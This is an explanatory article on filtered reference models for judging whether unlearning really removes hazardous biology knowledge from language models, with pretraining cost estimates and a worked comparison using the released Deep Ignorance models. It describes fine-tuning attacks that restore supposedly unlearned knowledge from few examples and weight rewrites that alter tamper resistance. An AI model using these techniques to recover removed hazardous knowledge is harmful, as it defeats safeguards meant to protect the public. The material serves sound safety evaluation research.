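# What filtered reference language models cost, and what small ones can show about frontier models

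## What a filtered reference model is for

A filtered reference model is a language model that researchers train from scratch on text from which they have removed one subject. When somebody claims to have removed dangerous virology from an existing model, researchers can compare its behavior with that of a similar model that never learned the virology. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, trace this comparison to work from 2015, before large language models, and call it the gold standard of machine unlearning, the field that tries to make trained models forget.

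Suppose a developer announces that its model no longer contains useful knowledge about biological weapons, and cites a test score as proof. The model used to answer two thirds of the questions correctly and now does little better than guessing. Real announcements come fairly close to this. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the training data for its 2025 open-weights model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, so it matters a good deal whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden.

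### What the score measures

In pretraining, a developer starts with random weights and adjusts them over what are often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, so that the model gets better at predicting each next token. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average, over a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token. Loss on medical articles is a rough gauge of medical knowledge, even in models too small to beat chance on an exam.

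Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller collection of text. Unlearning means changing a trained model, usually by fine-tuning, so that it no longer has certain knowledge. The forget domain is the knowledge to remove, and the retain domain is the knowledge to keep. The two can be closely related. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, for example, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

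Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a common unlearning method. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) defines it as minimising the sum of two squared errors. The first pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a prediction) towards a random direction when the input is forget-domain text. The second keeps the activations on retain-domain text near their original values. This scrambles the processing of virology papers and leaves most other processing alone. The objective doesn't directly require the stored information to be removed.

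The usual test is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing yields 25%. The questions are designed to be harmless and cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, such as which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. To check that they were a fair proxy, the team also tested models on an unpublished set of 122 more sensitive questions. Models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning.

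The test has a known weakness even as a test of knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. Low scores raise a more serious problem. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. Their unlearning method lowered the score of Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters (weights), from 65.5% to 29.3%, with hardly any loss of general knowledge. Linear probes, simple classifiers they trained on the model's activations, scored only slightly above chance.

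Łucki and colleagues refuted that inference the same year. They took a public RMU version of Zephyr, which scored 29.9%, and fine-tuned it on five examples from the forget domain. It then scored 62.4%, against 64.4% for the original model. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain domain instead gave nearly the same score, 61.6%. Ten passages that by construction have no overlap with the exam cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the answers must already have been in the weights.

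Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran a more careful version of this test. They applied unlearning to a set of facts chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the set, and tested it on the remaining fifth. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy.

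### Why quick relearning needs a baseline

When knowledge returns after a little fine-tuning, the model may never have lost it, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on some of a set of questions about invented authors. The questions were written after the model's release, so it had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover. Its accuracy still rose on questions about *other* invented authors, because it had learned regularities in the questions.

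Models can also learn a real subject from scratch cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins. Even at 3 billion parameters, matching the unfiltered model's performance cost at most about 80 US dollars of computing time.

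If an unlearned model returns to its old level after 500 steps of fine-tuning, we can't tell whether 500 is a small number without knowing how many steps a model that never learned the material would need. Deeb and Roger name this as the main problem with measuring relearning time, "the lack of a reliable baseline for comparison". Their own method avoids the problem by using independent facts, but they could check that independence directly only with randomly generated birthdays. A model with no training on the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after the same treatment. That control is a small-scale filtered reference, and it cost almost nothing because the facts were made up. For virology or medicine, someone has to train a model without the subject.

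### Three models side by side

The full comparison uses an unlearned model, a filtered reference and an unfiltered twin. The twin has the same architecture and settings as the reference, but its training data is the complete corpus. In the cleanest design, researchers make the unlearned model by applying the unlearning method to the twin. The twin then differs from the unlearned model only in the unlearning and from the reference only in the missing text.

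That second difference holds only if the two pretraining runs are otherwise identical, with the same architecture, number of training tokens, and schedule, including how large the weight adjustments are at each stage. Filtering shortens the corpus, so O'Brien and colleagues let the filtered runs of their 6.9-billion-parameter Deep Ignorance models go slightly past one full pass through the data to train every model on 550 billion tokens. Without this kind of correction, the reference model might be worse at virology simply because it had less training.

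Researchers then compare the exam score, the loss on forget-domain and retain-domain text, and the relearning budget. The relearning budget is the number of forget-domain tokens needed to fine-tune a model to a stated level, usually that of the unfiltered twin. Fine-tuning done badly makes any model look robust, so Rathi and Radford chose, for each model separately, the learning rate that reached the twin's level soonest. Researchers measure retain-domain loss because a model so damaged that it predicts everything badly will also look ignorant of virology.

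An invented example shows how the measures can come apart.

| | Unfiltered twin | Filtered reference | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam score, forget domain (chance is 25%) | 62% | 27% | 27% |
| Loss on forget-domain text | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Loss on retain-domain text | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Relearning budget, in tokens | 0 | 40 million | 0.5 million |

On the exam, the unlearned model and the reference are identical. On loss the unlearned model even looks *more* ignorant than the model that never learned the subject. Then the fine-tuning starts, and the unlearned model is back at the twin's loss of 2.1 after half a million tokens, where the reference needs 40 million. It relearns 80 times faster. The obvious explanation is that most of what it needed was still in the weights, behind whatever the unlearning had put in the way. (The factor of 80 does not translate into a percentage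 of knowledge remaining. It is a ratio of costs.)

If the reference had needed only 0.6 million tokens instead, the same unlearned model's half a million would look like a good result, and the sensible conclusion would be that the subject is easy to learn.

The pattern in the table is plausible. Rathi and Radford found that their RMU models started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, and that this loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

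A model's relearning budget can also exceed the reference's. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medicine out of the corpus and also trained the model at intervals during pretraining to predict medical text badly. At about 1 billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to reach the twin's loss, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. Knowledge that slipped through the filter may explain some of that gap, but a twentyfold difference is probably due more to the added training making medicine harder to learn. This helps a defender, but it means the budget no longer indicates how much the model knows.

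### Why the reference has to start from scratch

It would be cheaper to fine-tune a trained model until it behaves like one that lacks certain knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested the most favourable version of this plan. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" with the same architecture on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs nearly matched. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned the language significantly faster than the oracle.

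The bilingual model had trained on 2 billion tokens and the oracle on 1 billion, but two further results make it unlikely that the extra training explains why the bilingual model learned Korean faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same oracle, picked up Korean at about the oracle's pace. The outcome was also the same in an arithmetic experiment where the team replaced the removed multiplication and division problems with other text. Earlier training leaves traces in a model's weights that may not show in its outputs, and a model with such traces is no use as an example of one that never learned the subject.

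Imitation from random weights worked, but it needs a teacher that already lacks the knowledge, or an unlearned model in its place, and then a long training run. The straightforward route is to pretrain the reference in full, which costs as much as pretraining any other model of its size, whereas the fine-tuning it helps to interpret may take minutes. Several groups have done this, so the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) goes too far in describing such retraining as computationally infeasible for modern language models. But nobody outside a large developer is going to do it at frontier size. Stella Biderman, a Deep Ignorance researcher, told Fortune that expense and time keep this work rare in public research. She added that the big companies "could absolutely do this", and that outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

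A filtered reference model only approximates ignorance, because real filters miss things. Even small leaks can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from stray phrases in them. Their own results show how much the choice of filter can change how well unlearning seems to work. At 1.8 billion parameters, their RMU model relearned medicine with 1.5 times fewer tokens than a model trained without the flagged documents, which seems close. But it needed 13 times fewer tokens than a model trained with the individual medical words removed. The error from leakage has a predictable direction, since leftover material lets the reference relearn with fewer tokens and so makes unlearning look better than it is.

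### Which question the reference has to answer

How much of this expense is necessary depends on the question. A researcher comparing two unlearning methods may only want to know which removes more. A single twin at one modest size is enough for that, because the researcher can apply both methods to it and compare the relearning budgets. The ranking does not strictly need a reference, but the reference shows whether the better method leaves a model close to one that never learned the material or is merely less bad than the other.

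Measuring how the effect of removal changes with model size requires more models, with a reference and a twin at each of several sizes, all trained using the same recipe. With only one pair, we could only guess at the effect at other sizes.

The developer's claim raises the hardest question, which is whether one particular large model has lost the knowledge. Answering it directly requires a reference model of the same size, trained on the same corpus minus the forget domain, and in practice only the developer has the corpus and the budget. Outsiders with access to the weights can still refute the claim with little effort; for Zephyr, ten retain-domain examples were enough. To confirm the claim without a full-size reference, they have to argue from much smaller ones.

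## Working out what a reference run costs

Money largely decides how far below frontier size a reference has to stay, and the amount is fairly easy to estimate. The method has three steps:

- training FLOPs = k × parameters × training tokens
- GPU-hours = training FLOPs ÷ (operations per second that each GPU achieves × 3,600)
- cost = GPU-hours × rental price per GPU-hour

A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A GPU is the type of processor most developers use to train language models. The factor k is the number of FLOPs that training needs per parameter per token. O'Brien and colleagues published every quantity for their Deep Ignorance models except the hourly price, so one of their runs can serve as the worked example.

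### Counting the operations

When a model reads a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. This "forward pass" therefore costs about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training then needs a "backward pass", which works out how to adjust the weights. For every layer it calculates how the loss depends on the layer's weights, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that result for its own adjustments. Each of these calculations is about as big as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs 4 and the total is 6. The rule comes from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. (The Deep Ignorance appendix gives the backward pass as 2, which would make the total 4. That looks like a slip, since the formula beside it uses 6.)

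O'Brien and colleagues measured a k of 8.32, and they attribute most of the excess over 6 to activation checkpointing. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and storing all of them can fill a GPU's memory. With checkpointing, the software stores only some of them and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This adds roughly a second forward pass, which raises k from 6 to 8.

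The remaining 0.32 probably comes mostly from attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. Those comparisons take operations that the parameter count doesn't account for. For a model like this one, with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, they add between 4% and 8%, depending on whether the software skips comparisons with later tokens. Adding 4% to a k of 8 gives 8.32.

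The model has 6.86 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens:

8.32 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs

(In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the parameter count in the formula should include only the weights in use.)

The number of training tokens is a choice, and it affects the cost as much as the number of parameters does. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, then spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. This seems a sensible place to stop, because the unfiltered model must have learned the subject for the filter to have anything to remove, but it doesn't have to be a good model by current standards.

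The reference models were trained on 80 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that about 20 gave the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. At that ratio, the same compute could have trained a model of nearly 14 billion parameters on 275 billion tokens, probably with slightly lower loss. But researchers repeatedly fine-tune a reference model to measure relearning, and each experiment takes half as much compute on a model half the size.

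### From operations to hours

Nvidia's H100, the GPU that the team used, has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOPs) at the usual 16-bit precision. Real training runs fall well short of this because GPUs spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. O'Brien and colleagues measured an average of 558 teraFLOPs per GPU, or 56% of the peak, with very little variation between runs. That is 70% of the achievable maximum of 794.5 teraFLOPs, a figure they cite from an engineering guide. A team training its first model should probably plan for fewer than 558 teraFLOPs per GPU.

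Dividing 3.14 × 10²² by 558 trillion gives 56 million GPU-seconds, or 15,632 GPU-hours. That is about five days on the team's cluster of 128 H100s.

The speed and k must count the same operations. The 558 teraFLOPs include recomputed operations, so they belong with a k of 8.32. Combining them with the textbook 6 gives 11,270 GPU-hours, which is 28% too low. A k of 6 belongs with the 402 teraFLOPs that remain after removing the overhead, which is 41% of the peak. Engineers usually leave recomputation out when they quote "model FLOPs utilisation", so anyone borrowing a speed from another project should check what it includes.

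### What a GPU-hour costs in late 2026

On 28 November 2026 an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price the Deep Ignorance run would cost about $46,000.

Rental prices vary, though. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists rates from $1.49 at the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure, so the same run could cost anything from $23,000 to $109,000. The cheapest offers may not include the 128 GPUs with fast connections between them that a run of this size needs.

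Waiting for prices to fall hasn't worked lately. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rental prices rose during 2026, even as the price of using finished models dropped. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) recorded a rise in the price of one-year H100 contracts from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. When the firm's analysts looked for just 64 H100s or H200s early in the year, half the providers they asked had sold out.

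Newer chips don't obviously make a run cheaper. An H200 cost $6.88 an hour in late November, 2.3 times the price of an H100. It does arithmetic no faster but has more memory, which might let a team switch off activation checkpointing. That would save at most about a quarter of the operations. A B200, from Nvidia's next generation, cost $9.52 an hour, so it would have to train 3.2 times as fast as an H100 to be worth renting. SemiAnalysis also noted that H100s can still give the best value for training.

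### The filter's share of the bill

Building and applying the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which added 0.83% to the compute of one training run. A simpler set-up, which filtered the main pretraining corpus using only a list of suspicious words, added 0.61%. About two thirds of the 0.83% came from running existing language models to label and rewrite the example documents used to train the filter's classifier.

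The word list is one reason the total is so low. It cleared nearly 92% of the pretraining documents by simple text matching, so the classifier only had to process the rest. Without the list, filtering would still have used only about 3.5% as much compute as the training run, assuming flagged documents are about as long as the others.

The filter looks more expensive when measured in GPU-hours than in operations. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is 18% of the time for one training run and would cost about $8,500 at the November price. At the speed the GPUs reached in training, the classifier's operations would have needed fewer than 40 GPU-hours, so most of the hardware must have been idle most of the time, presumably waiting for text matching on ordinary processors or for files to load. A team paying by the hour could do the text matching first on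 cheap machines and rent GPUs only for the classifier. It could also reuse the filtered corpus for any number of training runs, so training still accounts for most of the budget for models of this size.

Preparing a filter may take more compute than training a small model. This filter took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to prepare, before it had checked a single document of the corpus, while a compute-optimal run at 1 billion parameters takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰. Somebody training one small reference model therefore has a good reason to reuse an existing filter. For a 70-billion-parameter run on 15 trillion tokens, the same pipeline would add less than 0.03% to the compute. The compute needed to check a document doesn't depend on the size of the model that later trains on it.

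### A project costs about ten runs

The compute contract for all the Deep Ignorance pretraining came to $476,000, about ten times the $46,000 cost of one run. Part of the difference is that the experiment required several runs. The team needed an otherwise identical unfiltered model and wanted to compare several filter strengths. The models it released come from four long pretraining runs, with six different final stages between them.

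The released models still don't account for the whole $476,000 contract. Four runs of 500 billion tokens and six final stages of 50 billion come to about 65,000 GPU-hours, just over four times the single run. (Two further models, trained on deliberately falsified biology texts, would add perhaps 3,000 hours if each needed only a new final stage.) O'Brien and colleagues don't give the hourly rate they paid. At the $1.70 to $2.35 that SemiAnalysis reports for one-year contracts, $476,000 buys between 200,000 and 280,000 GPU-hours, so the released models would account for a quarter to a third of the contract. They would use all of it only at about $7.30 an hour, which is more than any price IntuitionLabs lists for 2026.

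So probably well over half of the money went on something other than the final training of the released models. Some of it must have gone on test runs and abandoned attempts. Some probably also went on idle time, because a team pays for a rented cluster even when it isn't using it. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, 128 GPUs for 60 days cost about $433,000, and training the released models would have kept them busy for only three weeks. Hardware also fails, and in their account of the project on EleutherAI's website, O'Brien and colleagues thank the company Prime Intellect for help with cluster problems during pretraining.

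The contract didn't cover everything, either. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the GPUs on which the team developed its filters, and the fine-tuning attacks on the finished models ran on Isambard, a British academic cluster. The contract alone came to about ten times the late-2026 price of a single run. At the lower contract rates, the multiple would be between 13 and 18. One project is weak evidence for a general rule, but ten times the cost of a run is a more realistic starting budget than twice.

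Repeat runs would raise the total cost further. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the data, produce slightly different models. With one run per condition, researchers can mistake a chance difference for an effect of the filter. Deep Ignorance has a possible example. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage from a novel, the unfiltered model scored 47% and one of the filtered models scored 54%. It's hard to see why removing virology would help so much. Replacement documents in the filtered model's final training stage may explain part of the gain, but chance could also explain it. The released models include no repeats with different seeds that could be used to check.

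A more careful design might train an unfiltered twin and models at three filter strengths, with three seeds each. Those 12 runs would cost about $550,000 with the Deep Ignorance settings. Twelve compute-optimal runs would cost about $144,000 at 7 billion parameters and $3,000 at 1 billion, where the cost is low enough that there is little reason to skip the repeats. All these figures exclude failures and idle time.

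### The gap to the frontier

Frontier developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so the figures for their models are estimates. The most widely used come from the research group Epoch AI, which lists xAI's Grok 4 as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

The reliability of these estimates depends on what the developer has disclosed. When the numbers of parameters and training tokens are public, Epoch AI multiplies them as above. Its figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B corresponds to a k of 6 and about 15.6 trillion tokens. For other models, it estimates compute from the number of GPUs and the length of the run. If those are also unknown, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

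Published estimates generally leave out recomputation, so the table gives FLOPs both with a k of 6 for comparing models and with a k of 8.32 for working out GPU-hours.

| Run | FLOPs (k = 6) | FLOPs (k = 8.32) | H100-hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 83 | $240 |
| 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 8.2 × 10²¹ | 4,100 | $12,000 |
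| Deep Ignorance, 6.86 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.14 × 10²² | 15,632 | $46,000 |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 million | $12.8 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²⁶ | 345 million | $1.0 billion |
| Frontier run in late 2026, extrapolated | 2–5 × 10²⁷ | 3–7 × 10²⁷ | 1.4–3.5 billion | $4–10 billion |

O'Brien and colleagues reported the 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs and 15,632 GPU-hours for their own run, and Epoch AI estimated the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for Grok 4. The other figures in the table are calculated from the formula, using the Deep Ignorance speed of 558 teraFLOPs per second per GPU and the November 2026 price.

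The figures are least reliable for the smallest and largest models. A model with 1 billion parameters often fits in memory without checkpointing, which brings k down towards 6, but small models also tend to use a GPU less efficiently. Neither effect matters much when the run costs $240. For the largest models, the dollar figures only indicate scale, because frontier developers own their hardware or negotiate long contracts, and they use newer chips. Their actual costs could easily differ from these figures by a factor of two.

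The cost of a compute-optimal run rises with the square of the parameter count, because a larger model also trains on proportionally more tokens. The 7-billion-parameter run in the table therefore costs 49 times as much as the 1-billion-parameter run. A reference model with 10 billion parameters would cost around $24,000, and one with 100 billion around $2.4 million.

The last row is based on Epoch AI's finding that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Seventeen months of such growth from Grok 4, released in July 2025, would bring a comparable run to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. But Grok 4 was unusually large for its time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, though it labels the estimate speculative. The same growth rate applied to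 that estimate gives just under 2 × 10²⁷. Runs above 10²⁶ should no longer be rare. Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that mark, and Epoch AI projected around 30 by the start of 2027.

Grok 4 used about 22,000 times as much compute as a Deep Ignorance model, the largest kind of public reference, which is a gap of 4.3 orders of magnitude. For a likely frontier run of late 2026, the gap is about five orders of magnitude. Errors in the estimates make little difference on this scale, since a factor of 2.2 is only a third of an order of magnitude. Growth at the frontier matters more, because if frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year and the public references don't grow, the gap widens by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

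Spending more would only partly close the gap. The 70-billion-parameter run in the table would cost $12.8 million without a twin, and needs as much compute as Epoch AI lists for one of Meta's 2024 Llama 3 models. Grok 4 used about 80 times that much compute.

### Costs outside the formula

All these figures cover only pretraining. Post-training then teaches a model to follow instructions and, increasingly, to reason through problems by trial and error. O'Brien and colleagues skipped formal instruction training because their tests consist of single questions. Someone comparing a reference with a finished chatbot would need to post-train the reference too, since a difference between the two might otherwise come from the missing post-training. The post-training data would also need filtering, or it could reintroduce the forget domain.

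The formula also leaves out the experiments that come before a big run. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, calls them essential before a developer commits to long and costly pretraining. A developer that builds a reference for its own model has already paid for these experiments and can reuse the recipe. An outside group must find its own recipe or copy a published one. Deep Ignorance copied its architecture from Pythia 6.9B, an earlier open model.

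For small references, salaries are probably the largest cost. The Deep Ignorance paper has ten authors. If three people worked on a project for a year at an assumed $200,000 each, their time would cost $600,000, more than the compute contract. For a set of runs training 1-billion-parameter models, compute would be a very small share of the total cost.

For a frontier developer, delay is likely to matter more than salaries. A reference the size of Grok 4 would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly five months. On Epoch AI's trend, frontier compute would almost double in that time. If the developer could rent another 100,000 GPUs at the market price, the billion dollars in the table would be a fair measure of the cost. But in a market as tight as the one SemiAnalysis described, it might have to use GPUs meant for its next model, and so lose time to any rival that didn't train a reference.

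## Using a published set of filtered models

A team that can't justify these costs can sometimes download a filtered reference model. The Deep Ignorance suite is the obvious source, and it also includes an unfiltered twin. Downloading the twin and one reference saves about $92,000 of compute at the November 2026 price, plus the cost of any failed attempts. Using published models also lets groups that disagree about an unlearning method test it on the same weights.

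Researchers without a reference model have to find awkward substitutes. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried to tell from a model's activations whether it knows a subject. They recorded the activations for a question that names, for example, a fictional character, and subtracted those for an anonymous version of the same question. They then checked whether the differences from many such questions pointed in the same direction. The ideal test of this method would use a model trained without the subject, which they call "prohibitively expensive and inaccessible". They instead compared questions about Harry Potter with questions about invented authors, whom no model can know. Their measure separated the two groups in all ten models.

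But the groups differ in other ways. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the others are about unrelated authors, and that alone might scatter the differences. The team could have used the Deep Ignorance models, which had been public for over a year, to ask the same virology questions of a model trained on virology and one that wasn't.

### What the release contains

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained 14 of them on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of annealing, a short final stage with more scientific papers and exam-style examples. The other four are copies from before annealing. The filters differ in how readily they discard a document:

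- The strong filter removes any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178.
- The weak filter passes those documents to a classifier and removes only the ones it flags.
- The extra-weak filter uses the same classifier but removes a document only if the classifier gives it a score of at least 0.5, where the weak filter's threshold is 0.0105.

The table covers the most useful models, whose full names all begin with "deep-ignorance-". The scores are for two cleaned-up versions of WMDP-Bio. The multiple-choice version leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the cloze version, the model scores each option separately, and its answer is the one with the highest probability. Guessing gives a score of 25% on both.

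| Model | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 0 | 0 | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| e2e-extra-weak-filter | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% |
| strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| e2e-strong-filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| unfiltered-cb-lat (safeguards added after training) | 0 | 0 | 27.4% | 24.4% |

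The extra-weak filter removes only a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong filter but has nearly 60% of its effect on the cloze score, so a small number of documents apparently supplied most of the twin's knowledge.

The model names are easy to mix up. The model called "Weak Filter" in the paper's main results is strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal. The e2e-weak-filter model uses the weak filter in both stages, and its results are in an appendix.

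The release includes intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, for most models. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists 101 checkpoints for pretraining and 11 for annealing, or about one for every 5 billion tokens. The six models with extra safeguards that the team added after training come without intermediate checkpoints.

O'Brien and colleagues also published the unfiltered data for both training stages, the two versions of the exam, and their filtering and evaluation code. They withheld the documents that the filters removed, as a precaution. Anyone could probably reconstruct much of that set by running the filter again on the unfiltered data.

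### A worked comparison

With the released files, a researcher can measure in four steps how close RMU comes to producing a model that never learned the subject.

1. Download `deep-ignorance-unfiltered` as the twin and `deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter` as the reference. Both load in Hugging Face's Transformers library.
2. Get the WMDP-Bio forget papers, which aren't part of the release. Li and colleagues share these 24,453 papers with researchers who register. Divide them into three parts, for unlearning, fine-tuning and measuring loss. Apply RMU to the twin with the first part, using the general biology papers from the same project as retain text.
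3. Test the twin, the unlearned model and the reference on `wmdp_bio_robust_mcqa` and `wmdp_bio_cloze`, using the released evaluation code. Run a general test such as MMLU as well, to check for wider damage.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model and the reference on the second part of the papers, trying several learning rates for each. Record how many tokens each needs to reach the twin's loss on the third part.

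The twin may already have trained on some of these papers, because its annealing data includes 11 billion tokens of academic text. The researcher should search `deep-ignorance-annealing-mix` and `deep-ignorance-pretraining-mix` for the papers in the third part and drop any matches from that part. Otherwise the twin's loss will be artificially low and both relearning budgets will be too high.

Step 4 costs little compared with pretraining. The longest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran used 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost around $230 at the late-November price. After this attack, their filtered models still scored below the twin on WMDP-Bio, so we know only that their relearning budget on that exam exceeds 305 million tokens. This is one reason to use loss as the target.

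In step 3, the unlearned model's target is the reference's score, which is well above 25% on the multiple-choice version. O'Brien and colleagues have in effect run this part of the comparison with a different method, circuit breaking, which trains small add-on weights so that the model's activations on forget text are at right angles to the original ones. The last row of the table shows the twin after both circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, which trains the model while an adversary tampers with its activations. This model scored 8 points lower than the reference on multiple choice.

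When the team gave the strongly filtered model the same treatment, its score fell from 35.4% to 27.8%, almost exactly where the treated twin had ended up. That model had little virology knowledge to lose, so most of its drop probably came from disruption to the way it handles biology questions. The same disruption probably explains part of the twin's drop, so the twin's low score doesn't show that it has less virology knowledge than a model that was never trained on the subject. A little fine-tuning brought the circuit-broken twin back to about its original score.

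Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, used the same twin and reference to question what relearning speed measures. They fine-tuned both on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates, with three random seeds. The twin needed 125 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, and the reference needed 150. They then rewrote the twin's weights to change how it responded to fine-tuning without changing its outputs. The rewritten twin needed 225 updates, although it had lost no knowledge. A similar rewrite of the reference removed its disadvantage on the training questions and most of its disadvantage on held-out ones, where it reached 54% compared with the twin's 60%.

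Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once researchers allow for this. That conclusion seems too strong given how short the attacks were. But finding that an unlearned model relearns 1.2 times faster than the reference would mean little, because the rewrite slowed the twin by a factor of 1.8. A tenfold difference would be much harder to explain this way.

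Glarou and Jaggi's medicine experiments are a good template for step 4. They tuned the attack to each model and averaged over three fine-tuning seeds. They applied RMU to the filtered model, where it raised the relearning budget by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, depending on model size. This measures what RMU adds to filtering, but testing whether RMU can replace filtering requires applying it to the twin instead.

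### Where these models fall short

The suite covers one subject and one model size. The models use the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, from 2023, and read at most 2,048 tokens at a time. They had no chat training, and EleutherAI warns that they "often fall into repetition" and don't follow instructions. So a researcher can measure their loss or give them multiple-choice questions, but can't usefully ask them to plan an experiment.

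The decision to stop training at about 50% on WMDP-Bio leaves little room for measurement. On the cleaned-up multiple-choice version, only 7.6 points separate the twin from the strongly filtered model. With 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone. An unlearning method that got a model halfway from the twin to the reference would land about 4 points from each, and one test could easily miss a difference that small. (Comparing the models question by question would help somewhat.)

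The results are more uncertain because there are no repeat runs. In the table, the model with the stronger annealing filter does slightly better on multiple choice than the one with the weaker filter, which is probably noise.

The strong filter also removes plenty of harmless material. In a test that included ordinary web pages, O'Brien and colleagues found that the word list caught 98% of the documents with relevant knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged contained any. The strongly filtered model therefore missed some ordinary biology, which may slow its relearning and make an unlearned model look worse by comparison. Repeating step 4 with the extra-weak model would show how much the verdict depends on the filter.

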